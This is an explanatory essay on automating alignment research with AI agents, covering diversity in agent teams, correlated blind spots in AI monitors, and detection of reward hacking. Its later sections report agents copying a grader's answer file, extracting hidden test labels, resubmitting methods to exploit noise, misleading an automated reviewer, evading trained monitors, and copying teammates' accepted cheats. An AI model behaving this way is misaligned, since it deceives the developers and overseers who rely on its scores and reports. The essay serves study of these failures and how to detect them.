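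Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. In 30 runs, the agents started from one human researcher's proposal, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. For jailbreaks, the researchers also compared three types of team, running each type seven times. In the first type the agents had no human idea, in the second they shared one, and in the third they had five different ones. Neither kind of guidance helped, and the unguided teams finished slightly ahead.

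Starting from five different ideas widened the search at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten out of eleven consecutive methods belong to one family.

The third test forced the agents to be original by letting them train a method only if a judging model rated its mechanism above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Some rise was guaranteed because the filter selected for much the same thing the ratings measured. The team with the filter scored higher than the team without it on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking.

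Chen and colleagues then audited the winners with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary winner, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and only slightly better than no training.

The power-seeking result looks somewhat like fixation. The agents could find a safer method that scored just as well, but they did not settle on it until the filter rejected their usual proposals. This also fits the evidence that narrowing mostly suppresses variety rather than erasing it. But each fault had only one filtered run, and the sycophancy result shows that an unusual method can score well and still generalise badly.

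People were no more original on this measure. The human ideas for the two faults were rated 36 and 41 for novelty, slightly below the agents' ordinary winners. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the core mechanism of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Anthropic says that the agents mostly converged on methods the research literature favoured, so researchers in the field may share much of what looks like a model's habit.

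### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The team with different directions did much better in April, but different starting ideas had no effect in August. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | April | August (jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Vague directions | Detailed human proposals |
| Did the team stay varied? | Yes | No, only for about 20 methods |
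| Teams of each type | 1 | 7 |
| Published methods | Recovered at most 0.23 of the gap | Gave the agents a good start |

The second row matters most. The August experiment tested whether a varied start helps and found no benefit. It provides little evidence about teams that stay varied, because none of its teams did. Only one team in the April experiment stayed varied, so its advantage could have come from luck or from one good direction.

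The benefit of trying different methods also depends on how good the standard one is. Five agents who refine a good standard method may do better than five who each try something else, but a team gains more from trying other methods when the standard one is poor. Weak-to-strong supervision had no strong published method, while the literature on jailbreaks and sycophancy offered methods that worked after some improvement.

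The August agents also read the same survey and each other's results, which probably made them more alike but seems to have helped them. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. For agents without internet access, removing the survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Making agents more independent could therefore make them less effective if it stops them from learning from one another.

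A better experiment would run several teams on the April problem, with some agents keeping their directions throughout and others free to drop them, and then repeat the comparison on one of the August faults.

### When copies share a blind spot

Suppose one direction would solve a problem, and each of nine agents has an 80% chance of missing it. If the agents are independent, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.8⁹, or 13%. If they all follow the same default, either all of them find it or none do, so the chance that all nine miss it stays at 80%. Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes the agents follow a shared default on half of all problems and act independently on the rest.

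| Number of agents | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 13% | 47% | 80% |
| 100 | about 0% | 40% | 80% |

In the half-shared case, nine agents do about as well as three or four independent ones, and adding more copies cannot bring the chance that they all miss the direction below 40%. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this, because a single agent misses the direction 80% of the time in every column.

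The ideas of people on a team aren't independent either, because some directions are hard for anyone to think of and researchers in a field read the same papers. The argument therefore needs evidence that the ideas of copies of a model overlap more than people's do.

There is some evidence that agents doing research become entrenched. *ResearchGym* (2026) examined more than 20 agent runs on continual learning, which means teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones. The methods had different names, but all of them combined small add-on sets of parameters with a penalty for changing whatever mattered to earlier tasks. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found more variety among eight agents working independently on one research task. They settled into five distinct "idea basins", but each agent then stayed in its basin.

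*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers from the same research areas. The AI ideas scored 0.554 on its measure of breadth and the papers scored 0.599, a difference of 7.5%. Breadth between ideas from different language models was 0.570, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap. The gap is small, though a measure of overall similarity may miss differences in method.

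Running separate sessions doesn't make a model's ideas independent. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that diversity fell sharply when a model generated one product idea per session. Each session presumably starts from the same first choice, while a model writing a list can see what it has already suggested. People working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

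None of these studies included a base model, so they don't show how much of the overlap comes from post-training. Copies of a base model also share weights, so they may overlap too. Post-training should make the problem worse to the extent that it leads every copy to the same first choice.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous when checking work than when searching for ideas, because overlooking a flaw may lead a team to approve an unsafe model, while overlooking a good idea slows progress. In the August study, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a method and another decided whether its code followed the rules. In at least one set of audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the test conversations and graded them. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of what deception looks like, all of these steps could miss the mistake.

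These models may also train models that are more capable than they are. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8 closes 72%.

### Work without a score

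Both Anthropic experiments used problems with a numerical score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), addresses alignment research that has no such score. It argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if the research agents are honest.

In their account, a company uses one generation of agents to study the next, and must then estimate the probability that the new model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. This requires "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is judging how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Another is judging whether a body of research is broad enough. Narrow defaults are a particular problem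 for the second task, because an agent would have to notice research directions that it had itself overlooked.

A third such task is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading (an invented figure), the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If all ten instead rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if each paper is sound given its assumptions.

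They expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, and only some of their reasons concern shared habits. Training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would rarely make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. People may also have too much research to review, and they may be unable to understand some of the arguments.

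Ordinary science has often corrected its errors by testing ideas and revising them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the decisive test is to deploy the model, and a wrong answer could be catastrophic. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* similarly argues that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes researchers can safely observe.

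This is mainly a theoretical argument, and others are more hopeful about parts of alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates empirical research, which resembles normal science and which people are fairly good at evaluating, from conceptual research, where people can do little more than think about whether an argument is right. It suggests that automating the empirical part could greatly help with automating the rest. Anthropic hopes for something similar from work on weak-to-strong supervision. If agents found a method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train models on tasks that people can't grade reliably.

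Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, worries about the conceptual part. He distinguishes an AI that doesn't try hard to solve alignment from one that tries but makes "innocent" mistakes because it isn't good enough. People notice the first problem because it affects easy tasks too. The second may be more serious because the AI's mistaken solutions to hard problems would look right to people and to the AI itself.

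Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism. One is that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick once models are good at it. As Forethought acknowledges, this reason concerns speed, and it doesn't show that models will be good at philosophy. Another is that people know many things they can't verify directly, which suggests that a model could learn to as well. This shows that such knowledge is possible, but not that training on checkable answers produces it.

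### The case for an earlier checkpoint

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes that if RLVR improves mathematics and programming at the expense of open-ended thinking, a company may already have a better model for philosophy among its saved checkpoints. The post suggests that RLVR may narrow a model's range of ideas and make its writing formulaic in ways that hide weak reasoning. It may also teach the model never to admit uncertainty, since "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer.

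The evidence for the second is a comparison of two OpenAI reasoning models. On factual questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, and its predecessor o1 16% of the time. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. The post's author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on conceptual work.

The Olmo 3 results are a problem for the first part of the case. On the Think route, nearly all the loss of diversity came during SFT, so the outputs of a checkpoint from just before RLVR would have been no more varied than the final model's. The model before SFT is the base model, which can hardly hold a conversation. The post also notes that even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned from the written reasoning of models that went through it.

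The Tülu 3 checkpoint from before DPO wrote poems that were about twice as varied as those from the checkpoint after it. But the later checkpoint, when prompted with Verbalized Sampling, wrote more varied poems than the earlier one did with an ordinary prompt. If the same holds for conceptual work, changing the prompt would be easier than changing the checkpoint, and might work better.

The strongest reply, which the post itself raises, is that research takes more than ideas. It also requires keeping a long argument coherent, checking each step and drawing on several literatures, and these abilities come largely from the same post-training that may entrench the models. The post suggests using a more varied model to generate ideas and a more rigorous one to criticize them.

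How well that works depends on the critic. Suppose 5 out of 100 ideas are good and the critic keeps 90% of the good ones. If it also rejects 99% of the bad ones, about 4.5 good ideas and 1 bad one survive. If it rejects only 70% of the bad ones, 28.5 bad ideas survive along with the 4.5 good ones. In mathematics, Lean is an almost perfect critic. In philosophy, the critic is a person or another model, and a model that shares the generator's assumptions may approve the errors it should catch. Training a model against an AI judge of philosophical quality would have the same weakness, because it would pull the model towards the judge's existing assumptions.

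The proposal is easy to test. Several families of open models come in base, chat and reasoning versions, and researchers could compare these on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. They could also ask questions with false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he did not prove this), and count how often each version rejects the premise. For philosophy, trained philosophers could grade the reasoning instead of the verdict. They could also grade each model's best answer out of many, so that a model with varied but unreliable answers gets a fair chance. A company that released an earlier checkpoint would have to deal with the checkpoint's lack of safety training.

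### Choosing models and organising the work

On problems with a trustworthy score, the evidence favours fully post-trained agents. They beat the human results in both Anthropic experiments, and no one has shown that a less trained model could do the work. Giving each agent a different, vague direction takes almost no effort, and the one team that worked this way, in April, did much better than the team without directions. The August study used detailed human proposals instead, which did no clear harm. The directions should come from people or from a survey of the literature, because Claude's own list was skewed. Someone should also renew them during the run, because the August teams quickly lost their initial variety.

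Agents that have settled on one idea may need a fresh start. *Fork-and-Flush* describes a method that periodically copies an agent's workspace, starts several new conversations from it, lets each run for a fixed time and continues with the best. The method broadened the search in tests on long research and engineering tasks. But the August agents converged even though they began each attempt in a fresh session with a new web search. Each time, they read their own notes, the shared survey and the leaderboard. Clearing the conversation is probably not enough if what the agents read next still points to the same method.

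Varying the tests may matter as much as varying the methods. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on one test for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. It would also make sense to run one team with a novelty filter alongside the ordinary teams, and to choose between their methods using tests that none of the teams could optimise for.

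People's time is most valuable on work that has no score. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI proposals matched the problems and motivations of human papers many times more often than they matched the approaches. This may be partly because an approach has more details to match. If the difference is real, people and models together would cover more approaches than either alone, even when they agree on what to study.

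Using models from different developers to review safety arguments is a sensible precaution, but the breadth figures suggest that it removes only part of the overlap in what the reviewers miss. A company can measure the remaining overlap directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another tries to find them. If nine AI reviewers each miss 20% of the planted errors, independent reviewers would almost never all miss the same one, while reviewers with identical blind spots would all miss the same 20%. The company should count the errors that all nine miss before it treats nine approvals as stronger evidence than one.

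## Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the person who chose the measure wanted, as when a student steals the answer key to an exam. If post-training makes models entrenched, their cheating might become easier to predict. But the models that developers use for testing and monitoring might also keep checking for the same few kinds of cheating.

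### Surprising solutions and exploits

When a model gets a high score in an unexpected way, it may have made a discovery or found an exploit, and being surprised doesn't help researchers tell which. Overlap Density, the "alien" method from Anthropic's April experiment, surprised the researchers, but they accepted it as a real way to learn from a weak teacher's labels.

A better way to detect reward hacking is to ask whether the person who set the task would accept the solution after seeing how it works, and whether the solution still works on new data that lacks the accidental features of the original test. For an exploit, the answer to at least one of these questions is no.

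An exploit can produce a correct answer, so checking the answer alone isn't enough to detect reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) therefore scores correctness and integrity separately. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It came across the grader's answer file and copied the answers, which were all correct. When Thaman removed access to the file, the same agent searched the log instead, much as chess players found the better move once the familiar one was gone.

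A case from the April experiment is harder to classify. The agents had to train a strong model to judge whether programs were correct, using only a weak model's labels. Some of them instead ran the programs and used the results as labels. This would also work on new programs, and it would satisfy someone who just wanted accurate labels. But Wen and colleagues count it as a hack because they didn't need the labels themselves. Their task stood in for problems where people can't reliably check an answer. For example, people can't run a safety argument to see whether it is sound. So "new data" has to include the situations that the task represents, as well as more examples of the same kind.

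Testing on more examples of the same kind would not have revealed other shortcuts either. In mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also scored well on separate test data that came from other sources or was harder. One pattern was that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem is often right. Elsewhere, researchers use this pattern openly and call it majority voting. Whether using it counts as a hack depends on what the task's author wanted to find out, and a monitor can't infer that from the code and the score.

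### Whether narrow models cheat predictably

If a model has a few habitual ways of solving problems, it might also have a few habitual ways of cheating, and developers could list them and block them in advance. The April experiment is evidence against this. Agents without assigned directions crowded into a few families of methods, yet none of the researchers had predicted the kinds of cheating they saw:

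- exploiting accidental patterns in the data;
- trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result;
- working out hidden test labels from changes in the score;
- running the programs to get their labels.

When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

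The cheating in August was more uniform. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full paper on that experiment, describes a monitor that scanned the agents' work on all 1,601 methods. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the suspicious cases in full and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise the score. In 10, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned step. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a method that the paper reports.

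Two-thirds of the cheating was of one kind, but the researchers learned this only by counting afterwards. They had also blocked many ways of cheating in advance. The agents never saw test examples, and a monitor had to approve their code before each run. In April, by contrast, the agents could have their answers scored without limit, which let them extract the labels. The kinds of cheating in each experiment depended on what the environment made possible, and a model's habits in choosing honest methods are a poor guide to how it will cheat.

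The 2.4% figure is best read as a minimum. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and made the final decisions, so it may have missed cheating that another model would have caught. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

How often a model cheats in one setting is also a poor predictor of how often it cheats in another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games and recorded which models used them. Grok 4.1 Fast opened a hidden file with the solution in 56% of trials and read its opponent's secret instructions in 26%. GLM-5.1 opened the file in 10% and read the instructions in 60%.

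Past cheating was a better predictor within a single run. In series of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The models had access to their earlier games, so a model that had found where the answers were didn't need to search for them again. The repeated cheating therefore may not indicate fixation on an exploit.

### Rare exploits and short tests

Suppose developers let a model attempt a task 500 times before training begins and read every attempt. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 attempts, they have a 61% chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If it appears once in 10,000, that chance rises to 95%, and they would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with narrow habits increases the chance of missing an exploit if it tries the exploit less often than the model will during training.

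Training involves far more attempts than most evaluations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model bypass the tests. Each run sampled 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about ten times in such a run even if its probability never changed. But training reinforces an exploit that earns a reward, so its probability would likely rise.

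How often a model cheats before training only weakly predicts how it will cheat during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach that step sooner, and some that rarely cheated learned the exploit quickly. With one loophole, answers hard-coded to fit the visible tests were at first rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass them, but came to dominate.

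Sampling more answers to each problem also tended to make the cheating start earlier. This creates a trade-off, because the extra answers should also help a model keep its rare but valid approaches.

Deng and colleagues used a few small reference runs to build a simulator that predicts the training step at which reward hacking will take over. Its forecasts of the typical step were off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. But the simulator is built from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has noticed.

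Since narrowing seems mostly to suppress variety, developers could ask a tester for several different exploits. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a report from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that the request matters a lot. It reports that when separate copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reviewed other copies' work, they were much more likely to miss cheating unless the prompt told them to look for it and described the kind to look for. This is one person's experience, mostly on unusually hard tasks, and such a prompt works only if someone already suspects what to look for. None of these studies compared narrow testers with more varied ones, so the idea that narrow testers miss more exploits is plausible but untested.

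### Monitors that share blind spots

Companies often have one model check another's work, but a monitor from the same family might overlook the same things. Two papers partly support this concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture, and that more accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training may contribute.

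Switching to another family may not help much, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. For one method of reading models' internal states, the average error correlation is 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, 9.8% of false claims would get past two models from the same family, and 8.2% would get past two from different families. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting one model's error rate from 20% to 15%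 would help about as much as using different families, lowering the share to 8.1%.

The measured benefit was smaller still. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. These models judged simple factual claims, which is easier than spotting a hack in a long piece of work.

Copies of one model share errors far more than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two samples from the same model and 0.59 between different models. Whether the different models belonged to the same family made no clear difference. *Hidden Clones* (2026), however, found a family effect in models that process images, with correlations of 0.67 within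 families and 0.53 across them. It estimated that 17 of those models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Wong and colleagues penalised Qwen3-4B during training whenever a larger Qwen3 model judged that it had hacked its reward. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the trained model learned to evade it. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. Most of what fooled the Qwen3 judge therefore fooled the others too.

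Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even when these monitors were right only 70% of the time, they suppressed cheating at least as well as the real monitors, whose accuracy before training was similar or higher. Random mistakes have no pattern for the trained model to exploit, so it may matter more that a monitor's errors are independent than that it is a few points more accurate.

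Training can also exaggerate a blind spot that several judges share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) rewarded small models for answering factual questions correctly or saying "I don't know", with other models as judges. At a strict setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions not used in training, the trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. Judges from four developers rejected many of the same correct answers, and a majority vote of five judges produced the same loss. Training could also exaggerate the errors of a monitor for cheating, though that monitor would fail by missing cheating rather than by raising false alarms as these judges did.

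Using the same model as a monitor sometimes works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had an OpenAI model review programs written by copies of itself, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which were plain to see in the code. When the evidence isn't visible, a better monitor may not help. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors relying on models' written reasoning mostly missed the hacking, and that a stronger monitor was only slightly better. On one task, the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias the models were exploiting.

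Monitors can also be too lenient towards their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer or more correct when they had just taken it in the same conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a program that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect by itself, so developers can avoid much of the problem by running the monitor in a new conversation. Similarly, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that four judge models each favoured replies to customer complaints written by models from their own family, though GPT-5 did so only slightly.

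### Falling diversity as a warning sign

A sudden loss of variety in a model's answers may mean that it has found an exploit or that it has found the right method, since a model may use either one on every problem. Suppose training ends with 98% of answers using one approach and 2% using another. The entropy is about 0.10 nats whether the common approach is honest or an exploit, because entropy depends only on the probabilities.

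*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) found that entropy also falls during ordinary training in three model families, so an alarm triggered by any fall in entropy would go off in most runs. Similar solutions don't reliably indicate cheating either, since the August agents used very similar methods for each fault and few of those methods involved cheating.

The opposite error is also possible, since a measure of variety in the text could remain high while every agent was cheating. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code to do it.

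*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, nevertheless calls entropy the most predictive signal that a run is about to fail. It says that entropy and a few other measurements give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, but this applies to failures of all kinds. It links reward hacking instead to a sudden jump in the KL divergence from the reference model, which can also mean that training has become unstable. It also recommends watching the spread of rewards within each group of answers. That spread falls to zero whenever all the answers get the same reward, whether they all fail, are all honestly right, or all cheat successfully.

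Diversity is more useful alongside a score that the model can't exploit. If the reward rises and diversity falls while the score on hidden tests stays flat, someone should read the answers. If the hidden score rises too, the model has probably learned a good method. Researchers could test how much diversity helps detect cheating by training the same model with and without the loophole in the environments that Wong and colleagues released, then checking whether diversity falls differently before cheating takes over.

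### Training at the edge of competence

Developers often train models on problems that the models usually fail but sometimes solve, because models learn little from problems they always or never solve. Critics argue that this rewards cheating, because honest attempts at such problems rarely succeed, so an exploit can earn more reward than they do.

GRPO's arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a hard problem, and the only one to earn a reward is an exploit. The exploit's advantage is (1 − 1/16) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.24), which is about 3.9. On an easier problem, where eight honest answers also earn the reward, the exploit's advantage is about 0.9. The exploit therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement on the hard problem.

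Wong and colleagues tested this by training on sets of problems that the model could initially solve 20%, 38% or 49% of the time. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with six of the ten on the easiest. Across their runs, cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Training for another 400 steps on that set changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating and not just delayed it. Ten runs per setting is a small sample, though.

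Models that have finished training also tend to cheat more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found this in most of the models and games they tested, and Thaman found that even models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more on harder versions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, models cheated less on a harder programming benchmark, and the paper suggests that the hacks were also harder to carry out there. How much a model cheats probably depends on how hard the honest solution is compared with the exploit.

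The order of the problems also matters, which complicates the advice to use easier ones. Deng and colleagues found that cheating began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than it did under many other orderings of the same problems. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are bunched together late in training, where honest successes are too rare to compete with cheating. Wong and colleagues recommend either easier problems or a curriculum, but their experiment varied only the difficulty, not the order.

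Another explanation is that repeated failure puts a model into a state resembling desperation, which makes it more willing to cheat. Roth and colleagues found little support for this. Telling models that they would be punished or replaced if they lost had little effect on most of them, and Claude and Gemini cheated less. However, the experiment tests the idea only indirectly, because it used threats in the prompt rather than a long series of failures.

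The type of post-training also appears to matter. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, cheated in 13.9% of cases, while V3, whose post-training relied more on SFT, cheated in 0.6%. Their entire post-training differs, so R1-Zero may cheat more partly because it lacks the training that discourages cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat in these tests, so extensive post-training doesn't necessarily lead to cheating.

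Avoiding hard problems has a drawback, since the curriculum that widened solution coverage relied on problems the models rarely or never solved. Closing loopholes may have fewer drawbacks. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 88% without lowering the models' success at the tasks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

So far, each model has had to find an exploit itself, but in a team that shares its results, one discovery may be enough for everyone. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests was faulty and would fail any correct program. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

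When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the first cheats arose naturally and may have been more common on problems where any agent was more likely to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this bias by choosing how many cheats each agent saw.

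| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied a cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

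Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. After the AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that the record gives agents a method that passes the test. Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

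A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the record labeled the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated without that label and 82% cheated with it. In another test without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

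These tasks are an extreme version of the edge-of-competence tasks used in training, because no honest program can pass them. The experiments therefore measure what agents do when they can't pass honestly, and cheating might spread less on tasks they could solve. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

The results still matter for automated research because the agents in both Anthropic experiments shared their findings, and in August they seemed to benefit from it. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, though nobody has tested this. Developers who study cheating should not treat every case in a team as independent, since 50 agents with the same hack may have copied it from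 one.
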